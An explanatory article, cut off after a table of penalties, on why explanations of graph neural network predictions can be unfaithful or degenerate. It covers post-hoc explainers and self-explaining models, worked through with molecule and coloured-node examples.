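# Explanations of graph neural networks that fail to explain, and how to detect them

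## Graph neural networks and the explanations given for them

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. Much data has this form, such as people and their friendships, bank accounts and the payments between them, or atoms and their bonds. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of candidate drugs, and companies use them to detect fraud or recommend friends.

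A graph neural network computes its predictions through layers of arithmetic, and nobody can tell from the numbers why it made a particular one. Researchers have therefore built methods that attach an explanation to each prediction, usually a small piece of the input graph that is claimed to have produced the output. This claim is sometimes false, and a false explanation looks just like a true one (for example, a few highlighted atoms in a drawing of a molecule). Users therefore need a way to check explanations, but many of the checks in use also fail.

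### From a molecule to a prediction

The molecule 4-nitroaniline, for example, has a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group (a nitrogen and two oxygens) on one side and an amine group (a nitrogen and two hydrogens) on the other. Each of the four remaining carbons carries a hydrogen. As a graph, the molecule has 16 nodes, one per atom, and 16 edges, one per bond. Each node is described by a list of numbers called node features. Here the list has four numbers, one each for carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, so a nitrogen atom starts as (0, 0, 1, 0). The task is to label the whole molecule "mutagenic" if it causes genetic mutations and "not mutagenic" otherwise. GNNs can also label single nodes or predict missing edges, but whole-graph labels are the simplest case to follow.

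A GNN computes its prediction by message passing. In each layer, every node collects the current numbers of its neighbours and combines them with its own, and the result is the node's new representation. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, give the general form of the step for a node v in layer k, which in plain notation is

h(v, k) = COMBINE( h(v, k−1), AGGREGATE{ h(u, k−1) : u is a neighbour of v } )

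where h(v, 0) is the node's original features. AGGREGATE is a function such as a sum or an average, for which the order of the neighbours makes no difference. The weights that training adjusts sit inside these functions.

A simplified version with no weights, in which each node adds its neighbours' numbers to its own, shows the effect. The two nitrogen atoms start with identical numbers but differ after one layer. The nitrogen of the nitro group then holds (1, 0, 1, 2), because its neighbours are one carbon and two oxygens, while the nitrogen of the amine group holds (1, 2, 1, 0). After a second layer, the ring carbon next to the nitro group holds (10, 2, 2, 2), and the last 2 comes from oxygen atoms two bonds away. In general, a node's representation after k layers depends on everything within k steps of it. A final operation, called READOUT by Dai and colleagues, combines all the node representations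 into one vector by summing, averaging or taking the maximum, and a classifier turns that vector into a label.

This spreading of information helps the network make predictions, but it makes them harder to explain. After two layers, the numbers stored at that carbon partly describe the oxygen. If a method then marks the carbon as important, the carbon itself may have mattered, or the oxygen may have mattered through the numbers stored at the carbon, and the drawing of the molecule will look the same in both cases.

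### Explaining from outside and explaining from within

A post-hoc explainer works on a trained GNN. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) sorts the methods for explaining single predictions into four groups. Some use the network's gradients or internal features, some alter the input and observe how the output changes, some divide the output score and pass the shares back to the nodes and edges, and some fit a simpler model to the GNN's behaviour near the input graph.

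Three of the explainers that alter the input come up often. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) learns a separate mask for each prediction, with values between 0 and 1 over the edges and node features, and then discards the edges with low values. PGExplainer, from *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), trains one network to score the edges of many graphs, so it can explain a new graph without further training. SubgraphX, from *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021), searches through connected subgraphs and ranks them by their Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that averages how much a player adds to every possible team. All three feed altered graphs to the GNN and use its outputs to infer what it used on the original graph, but this inference can be wrong.

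A self-explaining GNN produces the explanation as a step in making the prediction. (Papers also call such models "self-explainable" or "self-interpretable".) It has two parts. The extractor e takes the graph G and selects an explanation e(G), and the classifier g turns that explanation into a label, so the whole model f is

f(G) = g(e(G)).

For 4-nitroaniline, the extractor might pass only the nitro group to the classifier, which might then predict "mutagenic". Since the classifier receives nothing else, the nitro group seems to be the reason for the prediction. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that people generally consider built-in explanations more trustworthy for this sort of reason, but give evidence that the trust is often misplaced.

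The argument has two flaws. Many self-explaining models do not delete the unselected parts but multiply each edge or node by its score, so a bond with a score of 0.2 still passes on a weak signal. The bigger flaw is that the extractor is itself a neural network that processes the entire molecule before it selects anything. That computation is part of the model's reasoning, but none of it has to appear in the selected part. An early empirical check, *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023), concluded that it is hard to call such models faithful by design, at least for graph classification. The results depended heavily on the data set, especially when compared with an uninformed baseline.

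### From scores to a subgraph

Most methods in both families give each node or edge a relevance score from 0 to 1. To turn these scores into a subgraph, one can keep everything above a threshold or keep only the highest-scoring parts. The second rule, called top-k, keeps either a fixed number k of the parts or a fixed share of them.

Suppose an extractor gives the nitro group's nitrogen a score of 0.95, its two oxygens 0.85 each, the ring carbon beside it 0.60, the amine nitrogen 0.55, and every other atom less than 0.30. The same model and scores can then produce different explanations, depending on how atoms are selected. A threshold of 0.9 selects only the nitro nitrogen, while a threshold of 0.5 selects five atoms from both ends of the molecule. Taking the three highest-scoring atoms selects exactly the nitro group, the explanation a chemist would prefer.

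There is no standard cutoff for deciding which nodes belong to an explanation. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, studied three self-explaining GNNs and needed a different rule for each. For SMGNN they used a threshold of 0.5. When no node in a graph reached it, they first rescaled that graph's scores to range from 0 to 1. For GSAT they mostly used 0.9, because its scores are probabilities of sampling a node, and they wanted only nodes that the model would keep consistently. DIR selects a fixed share of the graph during training, so they left its selection unchanged. These choices are sensible, but they determine part of what the user sees.

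A threshold can return nothing or the whole graph, while top-k returns k parts whether the model used two or twenty. Luo and colleagues, for example, drew the ten top-ranked edges for every molecule. *GStarX* (2022), which introduced another explainer, notes that including more nodes generally improves an explanation's test scores. For this reason, Yuan and colleagues recommend in their survey that explainers be compared using explanations of the same size.

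### Faithful, plausible, sufficient, necessary

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how well it matches what people expect the reason to be. An explanation can easily have one without the other. For example, a model might learn a crude pattern from its training data and label any molecule with six or more carbon atoms as mutagenic. For 4-nitroaniline, an explanation that marks the carbon ring would then be faithful but seem odd to a chemist, while one that marks the nitro group would be plausible but unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which drew this distinction for language models, warned against conflating the two properties.

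This confusion has arisen in GNN research over the same chemical structures. Ying and colleagues treated it as a success for GNNExplainer that the method marked the carbon ring together with the amine and nitro groups in mutagenic molecules. A year later, Luo and colleagues treated marking the ring as a fault, because carbon rings occur in mutagenic and harmless molecules alike. Both judgements are about chemistry and don't establish whether the GNN used the ring.

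Researchers test an explanation's faithfulness by changing the graph and checking whether the prediction changes. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when they change the complement, which is everything in the graph outside the explanation. It is necessary if altering or removing it changes the prediction. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) took the two terms from logic, where S is sufficient for N, and N is necessary for S, if N holds whenever S does. To measure sufficiency and necessity, the paper borrowed the probabilities of each from the theory of causation.

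Four imaginary models show how the two properties combine. Each labels 4-nitroaniline as mutagenic, and the explanation given each time is the nitro group.

| The model answers "mutagenic" if the molecule has | Is the nitro group sufficient? | Is it necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| a nitro group | yes | yes |
| a nitro group or an amine group | yes | no, the amine group is still there |
| a nitro group and an amine group | no, the amine group must stay too | yes |
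| at least six carbon atoms | no | no |

The nitro group fully explains the prediction only for the model in the top row of the table. It is half of the explanation for the model that needs both groups. It has nothing to do with the prediction of the model that counts carbon atoms, although it is an equally plausible explanation for every model in the table.

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) describes a faithful explanation as one that contains "all and only the elements responsible for the prediction". It measures the degrees of sufficiency and necessity over many alterations and takes their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. For example, a sufficiency of 0.9 and a necessity of 0.1 give 0.18. This score is strict, since under the "nitro or amine" rule the nitro group would score zero even though the model used it, because removing it never changes the answer.

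If researchers only ever remove the explanation as a whole, the entire molecule passes both tests, because there is no complement left to change and no prediction without the molecule. This is one reason they ask for small explanations and also alter them piece by piece. Testing part of a molecule can also be a problem, because the fragment may be out of distribution, meaning unlike the graphs in the training data. A lone nitro group cut from its ring is out of distribution, so the model's output on it may be weak evidence of how the model treats whole molecules.

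### How explanations fail

The simplest failure is leaving out something the model needs. If a model needs both the nitro and the amine group but the explanation marks only the nitro group, the user will think the amine group is irrelevant, and nothing in the picture shows that something is missing.

An explanation can also be redundant, meaning that it includes parts the model did not need. For example, it might mark the nitro group plus three ring carbons when the model responds only to nitro groups. The user cannot tell which of the marked parts the model relied on. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, traced redundancy to weak constraints on the size of explanations. They also identified redundancy as the root cause of inconsistent explanations from self-explaining models trained from different random starting points.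 This is plausible, because if an explanation has room for three surplus carbons, it makes little difference which three are included.

A stranger failure is the degenerate explanation, which signals the predicted label but is unrelated to how the model computed it. Suppose the extractor of a self-explaining GNN processes the whole molecule, then selects a hydrogen atom if there is a nitro group and a carbon atom if there isn't. The classifier has learned that hydrogen stands for "mutagenic" and carbon for "not mutagenic", so the model is accurate, and its explanation for 4-nitroaniline is "hydrogen". But mutagenic and harmless molecules both contain hydrogen and carbon, so the presence of either atom cannot be the basis for the prediction. The extractor's choice of atom is a code that passes the label to the classifier. Azzolin and colleagues trained GNNs to use this same code on molecules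 and found that similar codes can arise in ordinary training.

They also point out that weak pressure towards small explanations lets in surplus parts, while strong pressure can favour a code, because a single atom is about as small as an explanation gets. Shrinking explanations is therefore not a safe way to remove redundancy.

Explanations may also change when nothing relevant has changed. This can happen, for example, when researchers feed a self-explaining GNN its own explanation as a new input. If the first explanation held what the model needed, the second should be the same, a property called self-consistency. *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) ties this property closely to faithfulness. In practice, the second explanation may drop some edges and add others. For 4-nitroaniline, the first might mark the nitro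 group and two ring bonds, and the second only the nitro group, which casts doubt on the ring bonds.

Unstable explanations are not necessarily wrong, though. Two GNNs with different random starting points are different models, and Yuan and colleagues caution in their survey that equally accurate models may have learned different relationships, in which case their explanations should differ. Stability doesn't show that an explanation is right, either, since the model with the hydrogen code would keep marking hydrogen under any small change to the molecule that left the nitro group in place.

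The remaining kind of explanation is plausible but unfaithful. It marks just what an expert would have marked, while the prediction depends partly or wholly on something else. Azzolin and colleagues trained models whose explanations came very close to the human answer, but which also relied on attributes that the explanations never showed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* argues that this combination may be the worst case when an interpretation has legal consequences. An explanation that marks a random hydrogen atom invites questions, but few people investigate an explanation they already agree with.

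### The data sets that recur

Four collections of graphs appear in much of the evidence.

- BA-2Motifs contains synthetic graphs, each a random base graph of 20 nodes with a planted five-node pattern (a "motif"), either a house shape or a ring, which alone fixes the label.
- Mutagenicity contains 4,337 molecules with labels for their mutagenic effect on a species of *Salmonella*; several papers, including those on GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, call it MUTAG.
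- MNISTsp contains images of handwritten digits, cut into superpixels (small patches of similar pixels) that serve as nodes, with edges between neighbouring patches and the digit as the label.
- SST2 contains sentences with a positive or negative sentiment, in which each word is a node and a parser supplies the edges from the grammatical relations between words.

Luo and colleagues, who built BA-2Motifs, give its size as 800 graphs in their text and 1,000 in their table of statistics. The table's total of 25,000 nodes fits 1,000 graphs of 25 nodes each. The dataset is especially useful because the rule behind its labels is public, which provides a ground-truth explanation, a subgraph known to determine the label. A particular GNN may not have learned that rule, however. Mutagenicity has only expert knowledge that nitro and amine groups on carbon rings tend to be mutagenic, and Luo and colleagues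 found no comparable pattern for the harmless molecules.

Even punctuation can be informative in SST2, because the node features come from BERT, a language model that computes each word's features from the whole sentence. A comma's features can therefore contain information about the word "dreadful" three places further on. Azzolin and colleagues needed punctuation marks that were truly uninformative, so they made their own version, SST2P. Every sentence in it has one comma and one full stop, both disconnected from the other words and given fixed features.

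### What a false explanation costs

Ying and colleagues offered GNNExplainer partly as a debugging tool, to help developers find systematic mistakes in a model before deploying it. For the model that counts carbon atoms, a faithful explanation would expose the fault within the first few molecules. If the explanation marked the nitro group instead, it would reassure the developer, and the model would go on to flag large harmless molecules as dangerous.

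False explanations are a greater concern in audits for discrimination, because somebody may want the explanation to be false. GNNs can amplify bias in their training data against people of a particular gender or skin colour, and Dai and colleagues propose that analysts study explanations to check whether a deployed model's predictions are biased. This works only if the explanations reveal any protected attribute the model uses. A company that sells predictions as a service controls the whole training process, and Azzolin and colleagues describe how it could train a model to use a protected attribute while keeping it out of the explanations.

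Misleading explanations can do harm in the laboratory even when nobody is dishonest. Researchers use GNNs in drug discovery, and Tai and colleagues warn of serious consequences when explanations guide scientific discovery or costly decisions. Luo and colleagues listed undue trust in GNNs as a possible side effect of better explanations. A chemist who sees the nitro group marked as the reason for a prediction of "mutagenic" may spend months making versions of the compound without it. If the prediction was actually based on the number of carbon atoms, the model will label those versions mutagenic too.

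## Theory: why an outside explainer can pick parts the model did not use

When a model labels 4-nitroaniline mutagenic, GNNExplainer looks for a small part of the molecule that gets the same label when the model receives only that part. This is often the part the model used to label the whole molecule, but the method does not guarantee it. PGExplainer has the same weakness because it optimises nearly the same quantity.

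### What GNNExplainer optimises

Ying and colleagues define the best explanation as the subgraph G_S that shares the most information with the prediction Y. GNNExplainer therefore maximises the mutual information

MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two labels, it is one bit when the model gives each label a probability of 0.5, and about 0.08 bits when it gives one of them 0.99. The first term is constant because the explainer does not change the trained model. Maximising the mutual information therefore means minimising the second term, the conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty in the model's output when it receives G_S instead of the whole graph.

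Taken literally, this objective rewards confidence in either label. A fragment that the model calls harmless with probability 0.99 also has an entropy of 0.08 bits. Ying and colleagues actually minimise −log P(ŷ | G_S), where ŷ is the label whose prediction the user wants explained. This loss is low only if the model gives the fragment that label.

Trying every subgraph is practical only for tiny graphs. The 16 bonds of 4-nitroaniline allow 65,536 selections, and 100 edges allow more than 10^30. GNNExplainer instead multiplies each edge by a weight between 0 and 1, which a sigmoid function computes from an adjustable number. These weights form a soft mask that changes smoothly, so gradient descent can improve it. One penalty adds up the weights to keep the explanation small, and another pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. GNNExplainer then discards the edges with low weights.

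Each weight in the soft mask can also be read as the probability of keeping an edge. The explainer should then minimise the average loss over many random subgraphs, but GNNExplainer computes the loss only once, on the averaged graph. Ying and colleagues justify this substitution with a convexity assumption, which they acknowledge does not hold for neural networks, but report good results anyway. The two losses can differ a lot. Suppose a model predicts "mutagenic" whenever the weights of two particular bonds add up to at least 1. With both weights at 0.5, the model makes that prediction, so the mask looks perfect. But if each bond is kept with probability 0.5, a quarter of the subgraphs contain neither bond, and the prediction changes for those subgraphs.

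PGExplainer keeps the objective and changes how the mask comes about. For whole-graph labels, a small neural network takes the GNN's final representations of an edge's two end nodes and returns a number ω for that edge. Luo and colleagues then draw a random number ε between 0 and 1 and set the edge's weight to

σ( (log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω) / τ ),

where σ is the sigmoid function. As the "temperature" τ approaches zero, the weight becomes either 0 or 1, with probability e^ω / (1 + e^ω) of being 1. For ω = 2 that probability is 0.88. Training compares the GNN's prediction on each original graph with its predictions on several sampled versions, and adjusts the small network to bring them together across all the graphs. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the trained network was up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer.

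### Two explanations with the same score

A made-up GNN small enough to check by hand shows what can go wrong. For each nitrogen atom, it adds up the weights of the bonds to oxygen (o), to hydrogen (h) and to carbon (c). It then computes

score = −5 + 10 × Σ max(0, o − 1) + 5 × Σ max(0, h − 2c),

where the sums run over the nitrogen atoms, and a sigmoid turns the score into the probability of "mutagenic". Suppose that every nitrogen in the training molecules has at least one bond to carbon and at most two to hydrogen. The last term is then zero for all of them, and the model's rule is simply "mutagenic if there is a nitro group".

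The table gives the loss for several selections of bonds in 4-nitroaniline, with a size penalty of 0.01 per bond.

| Bonds kept | Score | Probability of "mutagenic" | Loss | Loss plus size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 16 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.167 |
| only the two N–O bonds of the nitro group | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.027 |
| only the two N–H bonds of the amine group | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.027 |
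| all except the two N–O bonds | −5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 5.147 |
| all except the two N–H bonds | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.147 |

The nitro group and the amine group tie for first among all selections of whole bonds, but the amine group has no influence on the prediction for the real molecule. It gets the label only because cutting its bond to the ring sets c to zero, which switches on a term that never mattered in training.

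The last two rows show which group the model used, since removing the nitro group changes the prediction and removing the amine group does not. But GNNExplainer's objective does not measure the effect of removing the explanation. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) makes the general point that the mutual-information objective captures sufficiency. *Rethinking Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Non-parametric Subgraph Matching* (2023) describes a line of research whose objective instead reduces the information left in the complement. That objective would favor the nitro group here, because the complement of the amine group still contains the nitro group.

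### Small fragments that happen to give the label

Even without a strange term like the one above, an explainer can leave out most of what a model used. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, call this problem hindsight bias. An explainer that is given the model's prediction can search for the smallest part of the input that reproduces it, even if the model reached it another way.

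They tested this on star-shaped graphs with coloured edges, where the task was to decide whether one colour, say black, was more common than another, say blue. A model that compares the two counts needs all the black and blue edges. But a graph with a single black edge also has more black edges than blue, so keeping only that edge gives the same answer. GNNExplainer did this. Every edge it marked was relevant (a precision of 100%), but it found only 16.8% of the relevant edges. An erasure search, which looks for the largest set of edges that can be removed without changing the prediction, found 16.7%. Better optimisation would therefore not have helped GNNExplainer, because the problem is its objective.

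Schlichtkrull and colleagues' own method, GraphMask, found all the relevant edges with a precision of 98.8%. It learns a single rule from many graphs for dropping edges. At each layer, the rule uses only what the GNN has computed so far, not the final prediction. When they fitted GraphMask separately to each graph, it found only 26.2% of the relevant edges. PGExplainer also shares one network across graphs, which should help, but it works from the GNN's last layer, after most of the computation is done.

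There is a more extreme possibility. As *MixupExplainer* (2023) recounts, earlier work had brought GNNExplainer and PGExplainer under one principle, the graph information bottleneck. It selects the explanation G′ that minimises

I(G, G′) − α I(G′, Y),

where I is mutual information and α sets the balance between the two terms. The explanation should reveal little about the graph and a lot about the label. Huang, Shirani and Luo (2023), in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, proved that an explanation can be optimal by this standard and still carry no information about the graph beyond the label itself. This is a degenerate explanation, like the code that uses hydrogen and carbon atoms to pass on the label.

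The theorem assumes that some function of the graph contains all the information the graph carries about the label. This is true whenever the graph determines the label, but it can fail when labels are noisy. The formula also does not require G′ to be part of the given graph. This omission matters little for the hydrogen code, since most molecules contain both hydrogen and carbon.

To fix this, Huang and colleagues replace the general measure of information with the model's own prediction on G′. A lone hydrogen atom then scores well only if the model labels it mutagenic. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer already did this, but as a computational shortcut. Huang and colleagues showed that it also has a theoretical purpose. It protects only partly, since the made-up GNN above labeled two nitrogen–hydrogen bonds mutagenic.

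### Unfamiliar graphs and leaky masks

That mistake occurred because the model received a graph unlike any in its training data. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024) notes that existing methods typically estimate the probability of a label given a subgraph by running the model on that subgraph, which is often out of distribution.

The problem affects correct explanations too. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) found that the model's internal representations of ground-truth explanations and of their complements differed clearly from those of whole graphs. An explainer might therefore reject the right subgraph because the model misclassifies it in isolation, and keep a wrong one that happens to get the desired label.

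Message passing makes GNNs especially sensitive to this. Schlichtkrull and colleagues point out that a GNN trained on graphs whose nodes all have many neighbours may become unstable when some nodes have few. An edge can then matter only because it keeps the number of neighbours normal. GraphMask replaces the message along a dropped edge with a learned substitute. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* evaluates the model on generated stand-ins that resemble the training data. Researchers have also corrected the scores used in removal tests. Each repair introduces a substitute that somebody has to choose or learn, so the explanation depends partly on that choice.

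The weights in a soft mask can also create signals that the original graph did not contain. In the made-up GNN, suppose all the bonds keep a weight of 1 except the one between the amine nitrogen and the ring, which drops to 0.5. For that nitrogen, h − 2c rises from 0 to 1, and the total score rises from 5 to 10. The mask alone has made the model more confident than it was on the real molecule.

Edges with low weights can also carry real signal. Ten edges with a weight of 0.3 each together pass on as much as three full edges, but a threshold of 0.5 removes all ten from the explanation. Schlichtkrull and colleagues warn that any weight above zero can leak information, and GraphMask uses a distribution that can produce exact zeros.

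### When more than one part would do

If a model predicts "mutagenic" when a molecule has either a nitro group or an amine group, GNNExplainer's size penalty favours keeping only one of the two in its explanation for 4-nitroaniline, which has both. Including the second group would make the explanation larger but hardly raise the model's confidence. The user then sees only half of the rule, and which half may depend on small differences in confidence or on the mask's random initialization.

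PGExplainer fails differently here. Its score for an edge depends only on the representations of the two end nodes, which in a three-layer GNN contain no information about nodes more than three steps away. The two nitrogens of 4-nitroaniline are five bonds apart, so the scores of the nitro group's bonds cannot depend on whether the molecule also has an amine group. PGExplainer therefore cannot implement a rule such as "if both are present, mark only one".

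Huang and colleagues call such methods local. They argue that local methods cannot be optimal, even under the corrected objective, when several patterns can each produce the label. Their proof assumes that the patterns are small, occur independently and lie further apart than the explainer can reach, and that the irrelevant edges are random. The last assumption fails for real molecules, which obey the rules of chemistry. Their own explainer adds a parameter, k, to reduce the problem.

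Treating one of the patterns present as the natural explanation is debatable. A chemist planning to remove the nitro group needs to know that the amine group alone would keep the label. For that purpose, the explanation should show both groups, and preferably also that either one is enough. A single highlighted subgraph cannot express that either one is enough.

### Bounds on unfaithfulness and instability

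Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, gave what they describe as the first theoretical analysis of how reliable these methods are. They mostly consider predictions for single nodes. To measure how unfaithful an explanation is, they make small random changes to a node's features and edges, and compare the model's output on each changed graph with its output when it receives only the marked parts. Unfaithfulness is the average difference over the set K of the node and its changed versions, and they prove that

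unfaithfulness ≤ γ × (1 + |K|) / |K| × ‖Δ‖.

Here Δ is how much leaving out the unmarked parts changes the node's representation, and γ measures how much the network can amplify a change. The proof traces the change back through a two-layer GNN. The final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, can enlarge the change by at most a constant factor. The last layer can enlarge it by at most the size of its weights, and the smooth activation function cannot enlarge it at all. γ is the product of these factors.

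A small bound is useful because it means the marked parts nearly reproduce the output. When the bound is large, it is uninformative, since the explanation's actual unfaithfulness may be far lower. In tests of nine explainers on a graph of credit applicants, no method's measured unfaithfulness exceeded its bound, and ranking the methods by bound gave roughly the same order as ranking them by measured unfaithfulness (rank correlation 0.72).

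However, this measure has the same weakness as the objectives. The amine explanation in the table would have an unfaithfulness of zero on the unchanged molecule, and close to zero as long as the random changes rarely touched the nitro group. This may help explain why randomly chosen edges had the lowest unfaithfulness on most of Agarwal and colleagues' data sets. On a graph of credit defaulters, random edges scored 0.020, GNNExplainer 0.021 and PGExplainer 0.028. If a prediction barely changes when most of the edges are removed, almost any selection of edges will have low unfaithfulness.

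Agarwal and colleagues also bounded instability, meaning how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, but only for three methods. These were GraphMask, GraphLIME (which fits a simpler model near the node) and the plain gradient of the output. For the gradient, for example, the change in the explanation is at most a constant times the change in the node's features, and the constant grows with the network's weights. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer have no such guarantee. In the experiment on credit defaulters, GNNExplainer had an instability of 0.375 and random edges 0.376, against 0.036 for GraphMask. (Repeated runs on an unchanged input are a separate matter.)

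A year later, *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) proposed measuring whether an explanation predicts how much the output changes when the input changes, rather than whether it reproduces the output. This measure would show that the amine explanation is unfaithful. Lowering the weights of both nitrogen–oxygen bonds to 0.9 reduces the made-up GNN's score on the full molecule from 5 to 3, but the score on the amine group alone stays at 5.

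Wang and colleagues proved two results for networks that use graph convolutions (a common kind of message passing) and ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero. One concerns feature attributions, which give each input a separate score, often based on the gradient. These scores can describe the effect of node features exactly within a small region, because the network is linear there if the edges stay fixed. But a network with several layers is not linear in its edges. Suppose a signal passes over two edges with weights a and b and contributes a × b to the output. When both weights are 1, the gradient gives each edge a score of 1, which suggests that removing both would lower the output by 2. The output actually drops by 1, the same as when either edge is removed alone.

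The other result gives a lower bound on the unfaithfulness of subgraph explanations such as GNNExplainer's. The bound depends on how differently the model responds, on average, to small changes around the subgraph and around the full graph. It can be zero, so it does not prove that every subgraph explanation is unfaithful. The evidence that existing ones are often unfaithful comes from experiments, mainly on citation networks of scientific papers.

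Wang and colleagues varied the edge weights of one of these networks, Cora, by up to 0.5. GNNExplainer's unfaithfulness was 0.09 with its soft mask and 3.81 after they discarded the low-weight edges, so those edges were clearly not noise. The plain gradient scored 0.0007. Their own method, KEC, models the effect of neighbours at each distance separately. It had the lowest score, 0.0004, but its parameters are chosen to minimise this measure. When they instead deleted edges at random, the plain gradient scored 0.38, worse than the soft mask's 0.11.

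### Edges with a direction

All these results take the graph as given, but preprocessing may already have discarded information. Many GNNs require undirected graphs, so developers add a reverse edge for every edge, which removes the distinction between a payment from account A to account B and one from B to A. Sun, Li and Dong (2025), in *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations*, proved that the best subgraph of the directed graph shares at least as much information with the labels as the best subgraph of the undirected version.

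The proof uses the fact that the directed graph determines the undirected one, so the conversion cannot add information. One inequality in the printed proof has its sign reversed, but the conclusion follows from a standard result in information theory. In an extreme case, the label might depend only on which of two accounts paid the other, with both directions equally common. The directed edge then carries one bit of information about the label, which is lost when the edge is made undirected.

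Sun and colleagues built synthetic graphs in which edge direction matters, and used AUC to measure how well explainers ranked the edges of the planted pattern above the others. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means a random one. On one of these data sets, keeping the directions raised GNNExplainer's AUC from 0.793 to 0.914 and PGExplainer's from 0.778 to 0.905. On BA-Shapes, an older benchmark where direction is irrelevant, GNNExplainer's AUC barely changed (0.925 against 0.926).

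The theorem concerns what can be inferred about labels from a graph, not what a model used. In these experiments, the conversion removed edge directions from the graphs used to train the GNN as well as from those given to the explainer. The GNN therefore cannot have relied on the directions, and an explanation without them may describe it faithfully. That explanation would still mislead an investigator who reads the marked edges as the path the money took.

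## Theory: why a self-explaining model can be accurate and explain nothing

Self-explaining GNNs avoid the guesswork of outside explainers, but their extractor processes the whole graph before selecting any part of it. Azzolin and colleagues proved that several popular models can therefore reach the lowest possible loss while giving explanations unrelated to how they compute the label.

### Counting colours

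Their main example is RBGV, a synthetic data set named after its red, blue, green and violet nodes. Each of its 5,000 graphs has up to 100 red and blue nodes, joined at random, plus one green and one violet node with no edges. The label is positive if blue nodes outnumber red ones and negative otherwise.

The green and violet nodes carry no information about the label, since every graph has exactly one of each. A model can still use them to classify every graph correctly. Its extractor selects the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue, and the violet node if there are more blue. Its classifier predicts "negative" when given the green node and "positive" when given the violet one. For a graph with 60 red and 40 blue nodes, the prediction is "negative" and the explanation is a single green node.

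This is the same kind of code as the one with hydrogen and carbon atoms. The classifier did use the green node, but the model as a whole compared the red nodes with the blue ones, and the explanation contains no red or blue nodes.

The green node has no neighbours, so ordinary message passing cannot give it any information about the rest of the graph. Azzolin and colleagues used GNNs with an extra step in each layer, in which every node also receives the sum of all the nodes' feature vectors. If each colour is a separate feature, that sum is (60, 40, 1, 1) for the graph above. The green node can then compute its relevance score as σ(10 × (60 − 40 + 0.5)), which is almost exactly 1, and the violet node can compute σ(10 × (40 − 60 − 0.5)), which is almost exactly 0. Here σ is the sigmoid function, and the 0.5 makes a tie come out as green. In a molecule, where every atom has neighbours, ordinary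 message passing can carry the information if the network has enough layers.

### Why the loss permits this

The green and violet nodes form what Azzolin and colleagues call an anchor set, which has one node for each class, all present in every graph. When an anchor set exists and the graph determines the label, an extractor can select the anchor node for the correct label, and a classifier can turn that node back into the label. Azzolin and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that this pair achieves the lowest possible true risk, which is the average loss over all graphs the model might receive. The theorem covers GSAT, SMGNN and three related models called LRI, CAL and GMT-lin.

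The proof assumes that the extractor is "hard", meaning that every node's score is either 1 or a fixed baseline value, and that at least one node gets a score of 1, so the explanation is never empty.

GSAT minimises

L_clf + λ × Σ [ p_u log(p_u / r) + (1 − p_u) log((1 − p_u) / (1 − r)) ]

where L_clf is the classification loss, p_u is the relevance score of node u, and the sum runs over all nodes. The number r is the baseline score, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The bracket measures how far a score is from r. The proof for GSAT then takes four steps.

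1. The model labels every graph correctly and with full confidence, so L_clf is zero and cannot be lower.
2. Every unselected node has the score r, which makes its bracket zero.
3. The selected node has a score of 1, which makes its bracket log(1/r). With r = 0.3, as Azzolin and colleagues set it for RBGV, this is about 1.20.
4. A hard extractor has to select at least one node, so no penalty can be lower than λ × log(1/r), and the anchor node costs exactly that.

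SMGNN has a simpler loss, in which the baseline score is zero:

L_clf + (λ₁ / |V|) × Σ p_u + (λ₂ / |V|) × Σ H(p_u)

Here |V| is the number of nodes and H(p_u) is the entropy of the score, which is zero for scores of 0 and 1 and highest at 0.5. For the same model, L_clf and the entropy term are both zero, and the size penalty is λ₁ / |V|, the smallest possible for a non-empty explanation. The printed formula has the entropy term with the opposite sign, which would favour scores of 0.5. This does not affect the proof, because the term is zero for a hard extractor with either sign.

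The table gives the penalties for the 102-node graph with 60 red and 40 blue nodes. The weights, λ = 0.1 for GSAT and λ₁ = 0.4 for SMGNN, are those Azzolin and colleagues used for ordinary training on RBGV.

| Explanation | GSAT penalty | SMGNN penalty |
|---|---|---|
| the green node | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| one red node | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| 40 red nodes | 4.82 | 0.157 |
| all 60 red nodes | 7.22 | 0.235 |

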